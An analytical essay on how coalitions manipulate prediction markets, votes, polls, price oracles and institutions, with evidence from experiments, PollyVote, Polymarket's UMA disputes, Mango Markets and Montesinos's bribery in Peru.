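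Over the first week, markets with an above-median number of traders reversed 33% of the push, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets with high total trading volume reversed 31%, and those with low volume 19%. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, reversed 47%, compared with 23% for other markets. Traders can compare the price with an outside estimate, though this helps only if the coalition has not influenced that estimate too.

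Most of these differences fall short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The clearest difference was for recent activity. After a week, a gap of 4.9 points remained in the markets with more trading in the 24 hours before the bet, compared with 8.1 points in the others. Rasooly and Rozzi also could not assign traders or volume to markets at random, so busy markets may have resisted manipulation for some other reason. Even among the quarter of markets with the most traders, prices reversed only 37% of the push in a week.

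Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets where traders could exchange the market's currency for dollars. They moved each price up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The initial eight-point gap between the raised and lowered prices shrank but was still there six days later. Because the sample was small, they could not tell whether real money made prices recover faster.

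Earlier field studies had found much shorter-lived effects. When the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and then cancelled them, the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rhode and Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate political betting markets and found that prices quickly returned close to their previous levels. In historical cases, however, nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided this problem by choosing at random which prices to raise, lower or leave alone.

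They could do so only because the markets were small. The main experiment excluded any market in which a five-point push would have cost more than about $2, and the average market had 27 traders. A large exchange might correct a false price faster. But Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a push of a given size would last longer in a market with more money, because undoing it would cost other traders more and it might look more like the work of a well-informed trader.

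Traders on Manifold had no particular reason to expect these bets, so the experiment measured how unexpected manipulation affects a price. It did not test whether traders do more research when they know that a manipulator may be present, so the results do not refute Hanson and Oprea.

The experiment also did not measure how often manipulation leads to a wrong decision. If the organisation accepts any project with a price above 50 cents, a five-point push gets a bad project accepted only if the honest price was already above 45 cents. But Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet in each market, and they think a real manipulator could do more by betting repeatedly and varying the amounts.

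### A market followed by a vote

Choo and colleagues tested what happens when one group trades and another votes based on the prices. They ran 14 sessions, each with eight traders, four managers and 14 rounds, for 196 markets in total. In each round, one of three possible states was true. Four traders learned that one of the other two states was false, and the remaining four learned that the other was false. No trader knew the true state, but together they had enough information to identify it. They had two minutes to trade three contracts, one for each state. The contract for the true state paid 10 units and the others paid nothing.

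The managers saw only the prices at which contracts had traded. They then voted for the status quo or for one of three policies, each suited to a different state. The option with the most votes won, and a tie meant keeping the status quo. The right policy earned every manager 400 units, a wrong policy cost them 400 and the status quo paid 100. To maximise their average earnings, managers should have supported a policy only when they were at least 62.5% sure it was right.

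In 112 of the markets, two of the eight traders were manipulators. Each earned 1,000 units if the managers adopted the policy for a state that the manipulators knew to be false, and lost 400 if the managers adopted either of the other two. In half of the sessions, everyone learned at the start of each round whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

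| Condition | Highest price identified the true state | Votes for the right policy | Right policy adopted | Manipulators' policy adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, announced | 93% | 88% | 93% | 2% |
| No manipulators, not announced | 95% | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Manipulators, announced | 75% | 53% | 59% | 21% |
| Manipulators, not announced | 68% | 47% | 43% | 20% |

For the markets without manipulators, the last column gives the policy that the same two traders would have wanted if they had been manipulators.

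The manipulators damaged the market, but the highest price still identified the true state more often than not. They earned an average of 605 units when their presence was announced and 667 when it was not, compared with the 250 they would have earned if they had done nothing and the managers had adopted the right policy.

When there were no manipulators, prices identified the true state just as often whether or not the managers knew that nobody was manipulating the market, but managers who did not know voted for the right policy less often. Judged by their individual votes, they gave up 37% of what they could have earned by always supporting the policy with the highest price. They kept the status quo in 14% of these markets, compared with 2% when they knew that there were no manipulators. A coalition that wants to block a good project might therefore only have to convince voters that somebody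 has tampered with the market.

The vote was a poor check on the market. When manipulators were present but not announced, the market favoured a wrong policy 32% of the time and the managers adopted one 23% of the time, so the vote prevented some mistakes. But it also prevented many good decisions, since the market favoured the right policy 68% of the time and the managers adopted it only 43% of the time. When manipulators were announced, the vote didn't reduce mistakes, since the market favoured a wrong policy 25% of the time and the managers adopted one 27% of the time.

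If the managers had always followed the highest price, they would have earned an average of about 200 units with announced manipulators and 143 with unannounced ones. The policies they adopted earned them about 143 and 113. If a single manager's vote had decided the policy, average earnings would have been even lower, below the 100 units available from the status quo. Combining four votes, with ties going to the status quo, recovered part of what the managers lost by not following the highest price.

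The managers might have done better by considering how far apart the prices were. When the highest price in a manipulated market was at least four times the next highest, it identified the true state in 25 of 28 cases. Yet across all the manipulated markets, managers voted for a policy other than the one the market favoured 30% of the time when they knew about the manipulators and 21% of the time when they did not. They showed no sign of learning from earlier rounds how to respond to manipulation.

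People may misplace their trust in panels as well as in markets. Choo and colleagues cite an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu that compared markets with group discussions when some participants had a reason to manipulate the result. The markets combined information better, but participants and outside observers trusted the groups more. An organisation that lets people decide which channel to believe could therefore rely on the one that is easier to manipulate.

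Choo and colleagues suggest that controlling who may trade could reduce manipulation and reassure the people who use the price. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy proposes identifying traders so that they can earn reputations for accuracy, or limiting the market to a small group of trusted people. But a closed market would exclude the outsiders whose information and money, in Hanson and Oprea's account, help correct a false price.

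The managers' only information came from the market, so their vote could accept or reject the market's result but could not add independent evidence. Members of the organisation who know something about the project might catch more of the market's mistakes. The manipulators were also more restricted than a real coalition, since they could not vote, bribe managers or talk to them. The experiment therefore shows how manipulating a market can corrupt a vote that relies on it, but not what happens when a coalition attacks both directly.

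### Traders who also rate

*Instructor Rating Markets* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in which students could both trade in a market and vote on its outcome. More than 200 students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute traded contracts on ten classes, and each contract paid according to the ratings that students in the class gave their instructor. A student could buy a contract and then submit a high rating to increase its payout.

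The researchers found little evidence that students manipulated their ratings. Prices predicted future ratings better than past ratings did, and most of the useful information came from students who were taking the class. This is encouraging, but one student's rating has little effect on a class's average, so a student acting alone had little to gain from manipulation.

None of these experiments let one coalition act in a market, a vote and a panel at the same time. To test the organisation's arrangement, researchers would have to give a coalition a budget to divide among the three channels and give honest participants in each channel some information of their own. They could then compare the combined verdict with that of the best single channel when the coalition spends its whole budget on that channel.

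## Combined forecasts in practice, and attacks on the sources they share

The best evidence outside the laboratory that combining forecasts works comes from American presidential elections. Since 2004, the PollyVote research project has averaged polls, a prediction market, statistical models and expert judgment into a single forecast of how the two main parties will split the popular vote.

### PollyVote's record

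PollyVote first averages the forecasts within each method, then averages the results across methods, giving every method the same weight. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2013) explain in *Combining Forecasts* that averaging all the forecasts in a single pool would give too much influence to the method with the most forecasts. In 2012 they had 22 models but only one suitable market, the Iowa Electronic Markets. If the models had all predicted 50% for a candidate and the market 54%, a single pool of these two methods would have averaged 50.2%, while the two-step procedure would have given 52%.

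They tested the procedure on the last 100 days before each of the six elections from 1992 to 2012. For the first three elections, which took place before the project existed, they reconstructed the forecasts from old data. By 2016 PollyVote had also added two methods. Citizen forecasts come from surveys that ask people who they think will win, and index models rate such things as the candidates' leadership and their ability to handle important issues. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts*, give the average errors in percentage points:

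| Method | Error, 1992–2012 | Error, 2016 | Clinton's share in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 2.8 | 1.6 | Overestimated |
| Econometric models | 2.5 | 1.5 | Underestimated |
| Experts (from 2004) | 1.5 | 2.1 | Overestimated |
| Index models (from 2008) | 1.4 | 2.6 | Overestimated |
| Iowa market | 1.3 | 4.8 | Overestimated |
| Citizen forecasts | 1.2 | 1.1 | Overestimated |
| PollyVote | 1.0 | 1.9 | Overestimated |

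Up to 2012, PollyVote had a lower average error than any of its components. The Iowa market was more accurate in 1996, 2000 and 2008, but nobody could have known in advance which method would do best in a given year. PollyVote also predicted the right popular-vote winner on 97% of the 600 days, compared with 80% for the market.

Averaging reduces error when forecasts fall on both sides of the truth. In 2012 Barack Obama won 52.0% of the two-party vote. One model had predicted 50.6% and another 52.6%, so their errors were 1.4 and 0.6 points, or 1.0 on average. The average of the two forecasts was 51.6%, an error of 0.4 points. When both forecasts are too low or both too high, the combined forecast's error equals the average of the two individual errors, so combining them is no better than picking one at random.

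Something close to this happened in 2016. Hillary Clinton won 51.1% of the two-party vote, although Donald Trump won the Electoral College and the presidency. PollyVote correctly predicted that she would win the popular vote, but its error was 1.9 points, not much lower than its components' average error of 2.3 points. Five of the six components overestimated Clinton's share, as did 75 of the 77 individual expert forecasts. The sixth component, the econometric models, underestimated it, and without those models combining the forecasts would have gained almost nothing.

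The Iowa market had the second-best record before 2016 and the worst result that year. If PollyVote had weighted its components by past accuracy, it would have relied more on the market in 2016. Graefe and colleagues speculate that the market may have done badly because its traders, who tend to be well educated and well off, disliked Trump.

*The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) predicted in October 2024 that Kamala Harris would win 50.8% of the two-party vote, and gave her a 65% chance of winning more votes than Trump. She won about 49.2%, so the forecast missed by roughly 1.6 points and had the wrong winner, though Graefe had called the race a toss-up. Graefe had also noticed that the poll-based components favoured Harris more than the others did, and warned that the polls might be overestimating her lead.

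### Market prices and stated beliefs

Six or seven elections are a small sample, and PollyVote's components draw on different people with different information. A forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, allowed a more controlled test. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) studied 535 volunteers who traded on 113 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate another nuclear weapon by a certain date. Traders had to state how likely they thought the event was before placing each order, so the researchers had both a market price and stated beliefs from the same people with the same information.

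They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up squared errors. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. Market prices scored 0.227, while a simple average of the stated beliefs did worse, at 0.283. The researchers then improved the average in three steps, using settings from an earlier year of the tournament:

- Keeping only the most recent 20% of reports lowered the score to 0.249.
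- Giving more weight to forecasters with better records lowered it to 0.217.
- Moving the result further from 50%, because averages of many people's beliefs tend to be too cautious, lowered it to 0.210.

The average of the market price and the improved beliefs also scored 0.210, so it was no better on average than the improved beliefs alone, but its advantage over the market was more consistent. It was more accurate than the price alone on 85% of the questions, a statistically significant improvement. The gain was small, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%, and most of it came in the first half of the time each question was open.

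Both studies show that combining can reduce honest errors, but neither tested a combination against a coalition trying to corrupt several of its components. Dana and colleagues point out that their volunteers had no reason to misreport their beliefs, and that stated beliefs may be less useful when people have one.

The three steps would also have different effects on an attack by a coalition. Weighting by past accuracy would help defend against it, because the least accurate forecasters had only one ten-thousandth of the weight of the best. Keeping only recent reports would make an attack easier, since the coalition would need to influence only the latest fifth. The last step would magnify any success. If a coalition raised the average belief from 50% to 60%, the adjusted forecast would rise from 50% to 69%. The same people supplied the prices and the beliefs, so a small group could have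 influenced both. The ten most active traders placed about a third of all orders.

### Components that read one another

A coalition may not need to influence the traders or forecasters directly. PollyVote's components use different methods, but most draw on polls. Experts read them, and many econometric models include them. Graefe and colleagues cite research by Erikson and Wlezien which found that market forecasts mostly follow the polls. Polls are therefore a shared input, a source of information that several channels rely on.

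This overlap reduces the benefit of combining, as the variance formula for correlated errors predicts. In the elections from 2004 to 2012, averaging the market with expert forecasts reduced error by 29% compared with the typical component, and averaging it with models reduced error by 28%. The reduction was only 20% for the market and polls, and 17% for polls and models.

In the 2016 election, the polls that other forecasts relied on were wrong. Nine of the econometric models did not use polls of voting intentions, and their average forecast was that Trump would win 50.8% of the two-party vote. That was too high, while the polls, the market and the experts all put his share too low. Graefe and colleagues suspect that the experts saw Clinton's lead in the polls and expected her to do even better.

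Polls and markets erred together again in August 2026. *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that pollsters predicted an easy win for Francesca Hong in the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, and that both Kalshi and Polymarket put her chances at about 95%. David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. As Kalshi's founders replied, a candidate with a 5% chance will sometimes win, so one upset doesn't prove the price was wrong. But anyone who used the markets to check the polls would have seen the two agree and had little reason to doubt either.

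A shared input has more influence than its official weight. PollyVote originally gave a weight of 25% each to polls, a market, experts and models. If false polls raise the poll average by four points and the other components don't change, the combined forecast rises by one point. But if the false polls also raise the market and expert forecasts by two points each and the models by one, the combined forecast rises by (4 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, which gives the polls an effective weight of 56%.

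The organisation's three channels could share a weakness if its traders, members and panellists all judge the project by one survey of likely customers. In the earlier example, manipulating the three channels separately costs $120,000. If the coalition can pay the survey firm $20,000 to invent the results, it may get the verdict it wants from all three for that price. Taking the median won't help, because all three estimates move. Threatening to confiscate stakes won't help either, because the traders, members and panellists are reporting what they believe.

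The market offers some protection, because traders, unlike voters and panellists, can profit from discovering that the survey is false. In the experiments on Manifold, false prices also seemed to recover faster when traders could consult an outside forecast, but such a forecast would not help if it relied on the same survey.

### The invented polls of August 2026

A coalition that wanted to corrupt a shared input would have to get people to believe the corrupted version. In August 2026 someone showed how little this can take. An unknown company called Median Strategies began posting on social media on 9 August and attracted about 20 followers. It released invented results for elections in Wisconsin, Nevada and Los Angeles.

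The Wisconsin figures showed Hong leading by more than 20 points. They agreed with the real polls and the markets, so comparing them with other sources would not have exposed them. When Hong lost, the company posted that it had got the race wrong by quite a margin, as a real pollster might have done.

The next day, 13 August, it released figures for the Los Angeles mayoral election that put the incumbent, Karen Bass, nearly 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman. It said it had surveyed 560 voters, with a margin of error of 4.1%, which matches the standard formula for a sample of that size. The Los Angeles Times' *Poll showing Bass leading Raman by double digits was bogus, company says* (2026) recounts that Bass's campaign account celebrated the result and the *California Post* based a headline on it. On 17 August, after repeated questions from the *Los Angeles Times*, the company admitted that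 the poll was fake.

According to AP's *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), social media accounts that collect polls shared the fake figures, but the New York Times, RealClearPolitics and FiftyPlusOne kept them out of their databases. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne noted that the company hadn't disclosed basic information, such as who ran it, and it did not answer their questions. FiftyPlusOne's head of research acknowledged that a company with plausible answers might have passed its checks.

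This kind of vetting protects only part of a combined forecast. PollyVote took its 2016 poll figures from several poll aggregators, so a fake poll would have needed to get past at least one of them to affect that component. But traders and experts also read the news, and a fake poll can influence them without entering a database. Averaging many polls limits the damage. One poll that is wrong by ten points moves an average of ten polls by only one point, though in a race with no other polls it would be the entire average.

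The phony polls immediately raised suspicions that somebody was trying to manipulate prediction markets. Their creator, a 21-year-old recent graduate, denied betting on the races and called the polls a social experiment. The Los Angeles Times' *Recent college graduate identified as creator of phony L.A. mayor's race poll* (2026) reports that the idea came from a Senate primary in Michigan, where polls and markets had pointed to a much wider margin than the actual result.

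Reporters found no evidence of trading either. Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* cites people familiar with Kalshi's checks, who said the poll's author had an account there but had not bet on any of the races. He did not appear to have an account on Polymarket's US app, but Polymarket was still checking its overseas platform, where people can trade anonymously. The episode shows how a coalition could reach several channels at once, but it isn't a known case of market manipulation.

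Kalshi also told NPR that its markets "barely reacted" to the fake polls. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, traders were more careful than the campaign and the newspaper, as one would expect if a market rewards people for checking. Kalshi also said that a trader's bet of more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary moved the odds for only nine seconds. But a market that recovers quickly from one large trade can still be wrong. Grigera Naón notes that Kalshi and Polymarket gave Pratt about a 75% chance of reaching the run-off, and he finished third.

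### Bitcoin contracts and the price they settle on

A shared input can also be a price that contracts read automatically. The five-minute Bitcoin contracts that Dai and colleagues studied settle on a price from Chainlink, a service that supplies outside data to blockchain programs. People who hold these contracts can try to move that price by trading Bitcoin itself just before the close.

Chainlink's price is a combination of other prices. Several firms each calculate an average price across many exchanges, giving more weight to exchanges with more trading. Independent operators each take the median of these averages, and the network then takes the median of the operators' figures. It seems an attacker would need to move the price on many exchanges at once.

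Manipulating the price on one large exchange can be enough to distort a median taken across several, because traders who exploit price gaps quickly move the other exchanges' prices too. Binance's price was typically within about 0.025% of Chainlink's.

Müller and colleagues found that links of this kind make a price more expensive to move. But here the attacker may need to move the price only slightly. Bitcoin's price typically changed by less than 0.07% over five minutes, so many contracts were close to the line between winning and losing. In the cycles that Dai and colleagues classed as manipulated, net trading on Binance in the last ten seconds averaged about $1.7 million, compared with $68,000 in the other cycles. The attacker needs this much capital but loses only part of it.

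The trading was heaviest when it had the best chance of changing the result. In about 6% of cycles, market prices still gave the two sides nearly equal odds ten seconds before the close. The late surge in trading on Binance was about 3.9 times as large in these cycles as in the others, and a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. Moving the price once could also affect more than one contract, because every third five-minute contract closed at the same time as a 15-minute contract that used the same Chainlink price. The reversals were larger at those closes.

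Estimates of the money involved differ widely. Singapore Management University, where one of the researchers works, reports that roughly $1.28 million moved from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. The November 2026 version of the study puts the manipulators' gains at the $8.2 million given earlier, but that total ranges from $4.1 million to $10 million under the other definitions of a manipulator that the researchers tried.

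Luck may also explain part of the difference, since the accounts were chosen partly for their winnings in manipulated cycles, and accounts that had simply been lucky in those cycles could break even in the others. The contracts' outcomes are better evidence because they don't depend on which accounts the researchers selected. In the 79 days before Polymarket began to change its settlement rule, a side that the market rated at 90% or more lost 27% of the time when there was a late push against it, compared with 0.7% in normal cycles. Once the contract settled on a 60-second average, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%.

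The effect was also much weaker in the 15-minute contracts. Late trading on Binance rose by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contracts, and the researchers found no detectable effect on the price and no reversal. They compared quarter-hour closes with other closes, before and after the contract's launch, to separate its effect from the usual burst of automated trading on the quarter-hour. The 15-minute contract was the most heavily traded of Polymarket's short-term cryptocurrency contracts at the time, so a lack of money at stake is not a good explanation for the weaker effect.

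In Dai and colleagues' model, either an informed trader or a random trader buys or sells Bitcoin in each round. A longer contract is harder to manipulate because a final push can change the result only if purchases and sales have nearly balanced, leaving the price close to where it started. If informed traders place 40% of the orders, the chance of this is 50% after one round, 32% after three and 12% after nine. The manipulator can still move the price after nine rounds, but doing so will seldom change the result.

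Neither remedy would work as well against false information, because a fake poll can be left in place for free, while holding Bitcoin's price away from its true level for a full minute is expensive. PollyVote averages the Iowa market's price over seven days to smooth out brief fluctuations. If a fake poll moved the price for four days before somebody exposed it, the seven-day average would still move by more than half as much as the price did.

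## Cases in which one actor influenced several channels

A few people have influenced several channels at once and left records of how they did it.

Holders of UMA tokens vote to settle Polymarket's disputed contracts, and nothing prevents the same person from betting on a contract and voting on its outcome.

### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025 Polymarket offered a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, and traders exchanged about $7 million on it. According to the news site The Block, the price of "yes" rose from 9 cents to $1 between 24 and 25 March, although the two governments had not reached an agreement. Somebody had proposed "yes" as the outcome and others had challenged it. Polymarket clarified that it was too early to settle the contract, but UMA's voters chose "yes". Polymarket said the result went against its clarification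 but refused refunds because this "wasn't a market failure".

A CoinDesk article, *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), identified one "yes" voter, a wallet called BornTooLate.eth. It held about 1.3 million UMA tokens, making its owner one of the five largest voters. That many tokens would have cost more than $2 million, and the owner had started buying them more than a year earlier. Yet the biggest winner on the contract made only about $55,000, and the biggest loser lost about $73,000.

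The owner still had the tokens after the vote, so they had not spent the $2 million. UMA fines voters in the minority and gives the money to the majority, so a large holder who wins a false result pays no fine and may collect money from the voters who were right. The main cost is any fall in the token's price. Liu and colleagues point out that this loss is unrelated to what an attacker could gain from a particular market and does not compensate the traders who were cheated.

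The fine also gives honest voters a reason to follow a large holder. A voter who is almost certain that the right answer is "no", but thinks "yes" has a 70% chance of winning, expects a 70% chance of a fine for voting "no". Oxford Law Blogs (2026) makes this criticism of Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service that pays jurors for correctly predicting the majority, and compares Polymarket's procedure to it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when large holders visibly back a false outcome early, and give the Ukraine contract as an example.

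UMA's supporters deny that there was an attack and say the system worked as intended. No one has publicly shown that the owner of BornTooLate.eth had a bet on the contract. A coalition could have made more than the $55,000, since one owner can spread bets over several accounts. There is strong evidence that voters overrode both the public facts and Polymarket's own instructions, but much weaker evidence that one actor controlled both the vote and a position in the market.

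### Who votes on Polymarket's disputes

Two press investigations in May 2026 looked for such overlaps more widely. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, covers a year of disputes. The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract under vote. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

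In *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor (2026) reports that the financial magazine Barron's analyzed a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had settled over a recent four-month period. In 36 of them (72%), at least one voter had an active bet on the market, and all of these voters voted in line with their bets.

Chance can't explain a gap this large. With 36 cases in a random sample of 50, the true share in that period probably lies between 58% and 83%. Timing may account for some of the gap, since the Journal looked at a whole year and conflicts may have become more common. But UMA held 354 votes on Polymarket contracts in March 2026 alone. If 72% of those involved a voter with a bet, there would have been about 255 cases that month, most of the Journal's total for the year.

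The two investigations probably counted different things, although neither article explains the difference. The Journal's figure is a share of disputes, while Barron's is a share of markets settled by a vote, and many disputes never lead to a vote. The investigations may also have used different methods to link accounts or different minimum bet sizes.

Such choices greatly affect the count when a single voter with a bet is enough to put a market on the list. Suppose 60 people vote on each market, and each has an independent 2% chance of holding a bet on it. Then 70% of markets will have at least one voter with a bet. A method that detected only one in six of these bets, perhaps because it ignored small ones, would find a conflict in 18% of markets. Neither figure measures how much of the voting power belongs to people with bets, which determines whether they can change a result.

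The perfect match between bets and votes in the Barron's sample is also hard to interpret. A corrupt voter would vote for the side they had bet on, but so would an honest voter who had read the rules, concluded that the answer was "no" and bought "no" contracts. Cases where new evidence went against a voter's existing bet would be the most revealing.

### The replies from Polymarket and UMA

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Both have an interest in saying so, but neither investigation proved that anyone had fraudulently changed a result.

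Lambur's reply considers only the votes that conflicted voters cast themselves. A large voter can also influence others, as happened with a contract on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump had told reporters that the two had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Devor reports that the price of "yes" reached 96.5 cents on 29 March without fresh news of a conversation. The apparent reason was that a voter with about 10% of the votes had announced on the chat platform Discord that they were voting "yes". Trading continues during a vote, so anyone who knew about the announcement in advance could have bought "yes" contracts and sold them at the higher price, whatever the final result.

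Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had talked. Dozens of voters switched sides and the contract settled as "no". Polymarket doesn't formally have a vote, but it influenced the result more than any other actor. Two voters who had bets that paid out on "no" had also voted for it. They may have been right about the rules, and they probably did not decide the result, because dozens of other voters switched.

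Polymarket also argues that disputes are rare, since only about 0.2% of its markets lead to a UMA vote. Independent records support this. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 challenges among 159,447 proposed outcomes, or about 1%. The share that reaches a vote is smaller because the first challenge only restarts the process. But contested markets can be large. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found that disputed events had attracted about $972 million in trading by October 2025. One contract, on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, accounted for more than $200 million. Large markets are the most worth attacking, so a low average dispute rate offers little reassurance.

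Another defence is that voters with bets do better research. UMA.rocks, a group that pools tokens and votes on their owners' behalf, dismissed a member of its voting committee known as Scout over allegations of earlier market manipulation. Scout denied manipulating markets but told the Journal that he regularly bet on disputes while voting on them. He argued that voters with money at risk study a question carefully, while those with nothing at stake spend five minutes at most on it. This is a serious argument, because a vote by people who have not read the evidence is not worth much. But once a voter has chosen a side, the bet rewards winning the vote rather than doing more research.

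Wen and colleagues checked UMA's results indirectly by giving five AI language models the rules of 259 disputed markets and telling them to search only for information from before UMA's decision. They used each model's majority answer from three attempts. Three of the models matched UMA's result in 88% to 90% of markets, and the other two in 78% and 71%. UMA's results are therefore unlikely to be mostly arbitrary. The agreement is weaker evidence about manipulation, because a coalition might corrupt only a few valuable markets, and a mismatch may only mean that a question was ambiguous.

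Polymarket and UMA have since changed the procedure so that only approved addresses may propose an outcome, although anyone may still challenge it (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*). By the time of UMA's *managed proposers update*, 177 addresses had qualified, and new ones needed at least five earlier proposals with 95% accuracy. The change should reduce careless and premature proposals, but it does not affect who votes, so it would not stop a large token holder from influencing the vote once a dispute had begun.

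Polymarket has kept some power to step in. In 2024 it overruled UMA's decision on whether Donald Trump's son Barron had been involved in launching a cryptocurrency token. According to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), the redesigned system that Polymarket planned to use for new markets from November 2026 can draw on UMA, Chainlink and other sources. More sources would help most with questions that a data feed can answer, and a data feed can't answer whether Ukraine has agreed to a deal.

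### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange where users could deposit tokens, borrow against them and bet on prices. Holders of the exchange's own token, MNGO, governed it by vote. In this case, the vote came after the attack on the price.

On 11 October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two accounts. One account then sold the other a contract on more than 480 million MNGO at about 3.8 cents each. Because he owned both accounts, a change in the price would only move money between them. The scheme depended on Mango treating the accounts as if they belonged to different people.

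Mango's price for MNGO came from an oracle that drew on three exchanges. Eisenberg bought MNGO on all three. Few people traded the token, so his purchases raised its price more than tenfold in about half an hour. Every increase of 10 cents gave one account a paper profit of about $48 million and the other an equal loss. Mango's software accepted the profit as collateral, so he borrowed against it and withdrew about $116 million in other tokens. When the price of MNGO fell back, the collateral became almost worthless. He abandoned both accounts and kept what he had withdrawn.

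Drawing prices from three exchanges gave Mango little protection because MNGO was thinly traded on all of them. Eisenberg had to buy on each exchange, which raised the cost of the attack, but that cost was tiny compared with the deposits he could reach.

Eisenberg then asked the members to let him keep part of the money. Under a proposal in Mango's voting system, he would return some of the tokens, Mango would use about $70 million from its treasury to cover users' losses, and the members would agree not to seek a criminal investigation or freeze his funds. He voted for the proposal with about 32 million MNGO that he had taken from the exchange, roughly a third of the votes it needed, but it failed.

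A few days later the members approved a second proposal by a large majority. Under it, Eisenberg would return about $67 million and keep about $47 million. He sent the money back and publicly called what he had done a profitable and legal trading strategy.

The members had resisted his votes, but they had much less power to resist his bargaining position, because by the time they voted he had the money and rejecting a deal meant risking the $67 million. They faced a choice like that of the organisation whose supplier of trading funds threatens to leave unless it gets an inflated contract. In both cases, every voter can vote honestly and sensibly and the attacker still gets paid. If the members had voted beforehand on whether anyone should be able to borrow against a paper profit in MNGO, they could have refused without risking any money.

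The settlement did not bind the US authorities. They arrested Eisenberg in December 2022, and in April 2024 a jury in New York convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge overturned all three verdicts. He set aside the two commodities convictions because the conduct had too little connection to New York for a trial there, which left open a trial elsewhere. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found that prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement to Mango. Mango let anyone borrow against collateral without promising to repay or explaining what the loan was for.

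These rulings concerned where prosecutors could bring the case and whether exploiting a program's rules counts as making a false statement to it. None of them found that the price of MNGO was genuine. An organisation that relies on the courts to punish an attack on its channels should therefore write down what participants may not do, because a court may have nothing to enforce if the software merely permits the transaction.

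### Montesinos and the price of institutions in Peru

The attacks on Polymarket and Mango involved channels built on the same technology and often used by the same people. In Peru in the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed people in the courts, the legislature and the press. These institutions are supposed to check one another, and their members have quite different careers. Montesinos filmed many of the payments and made some recipients sign contracts, so an unusual amount of evidence survives.

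In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used these records to compare the bribes. Judges received about $250,000 a month, politicians just under $300,000, and television stations more than $3 million. The owner of one station received about $1.5 million a month, five times as much as all the politicians together, and in return he let Montesinos review the news before it was broadcast.

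These payments total about $3.5 million a month, of which roughly 85% went to television. McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, since Montesinos was willing to pay so much more to silence it. They explain that television cost so much because he needed every important station to keep quiet, as any one of them could tell the public what the others were hiding. He had more choice in Congress. After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party had 52 of the 120 seats, so Montesinos needed nine of the other 68 members for a majority, and if one asked for too much, he could approach another.

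This matters for the earlier calculations, which gave each channel a fixed cost. Suppose a coalition gains $1.2 million only if it silences six stations, each of which would lose $50,000 by cooperating. The losses add up to $300,000, but each owner knows that the other five bribes are useless without their own cooperation. If the owners bargain for equal shares of the $1.2 million, each gets $200,000 and the coalition gains nothing. The sum of the fixed costs may therefore be far below what a coalition pays when it needs everyone. When it needs only some of many similar people, competition among them keeps the price close to what each would lose.

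Controlling one institution could also make it cheaper for Montesinos to control another. Baruch Ivcher, the owner of Channel 2, would not sell at any price. When the channel reported on torture by the security services and on Montesinos's income, the government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television stations, and in 1997 a judge who could be bought gave control of the channel to minority shareholders who were willing to cooperate.

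Control of television probably also made judges and legislators cheaper to bribe. A judge who takes a bribe risks public exposure, and that risk is much smaller if the television news will not report it. The bribes that McMillan and Zoido found were paid when most of television was already under control, and they might have been much higher with a free press. The monthly payments therefore show what Montesinos spent, but not what each institution would have cost on its own. The state also supplied much of the money, so he had less reason to economise than a coalition spending its own.

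Montesinos did not bribe Channel N, a small subscription cable news channel, because he thought its audience was too small to justify it. On 14 September 2000 it broadcast a video of him handing $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, an opposition member of Congress who had changed sides. Other stations soon showed the video. On 16 September Fujimori announced new elections, and in November he left for Japan. Montesinos fled too, and the Peruvian authorities brought him back in 2001 to stand trial.

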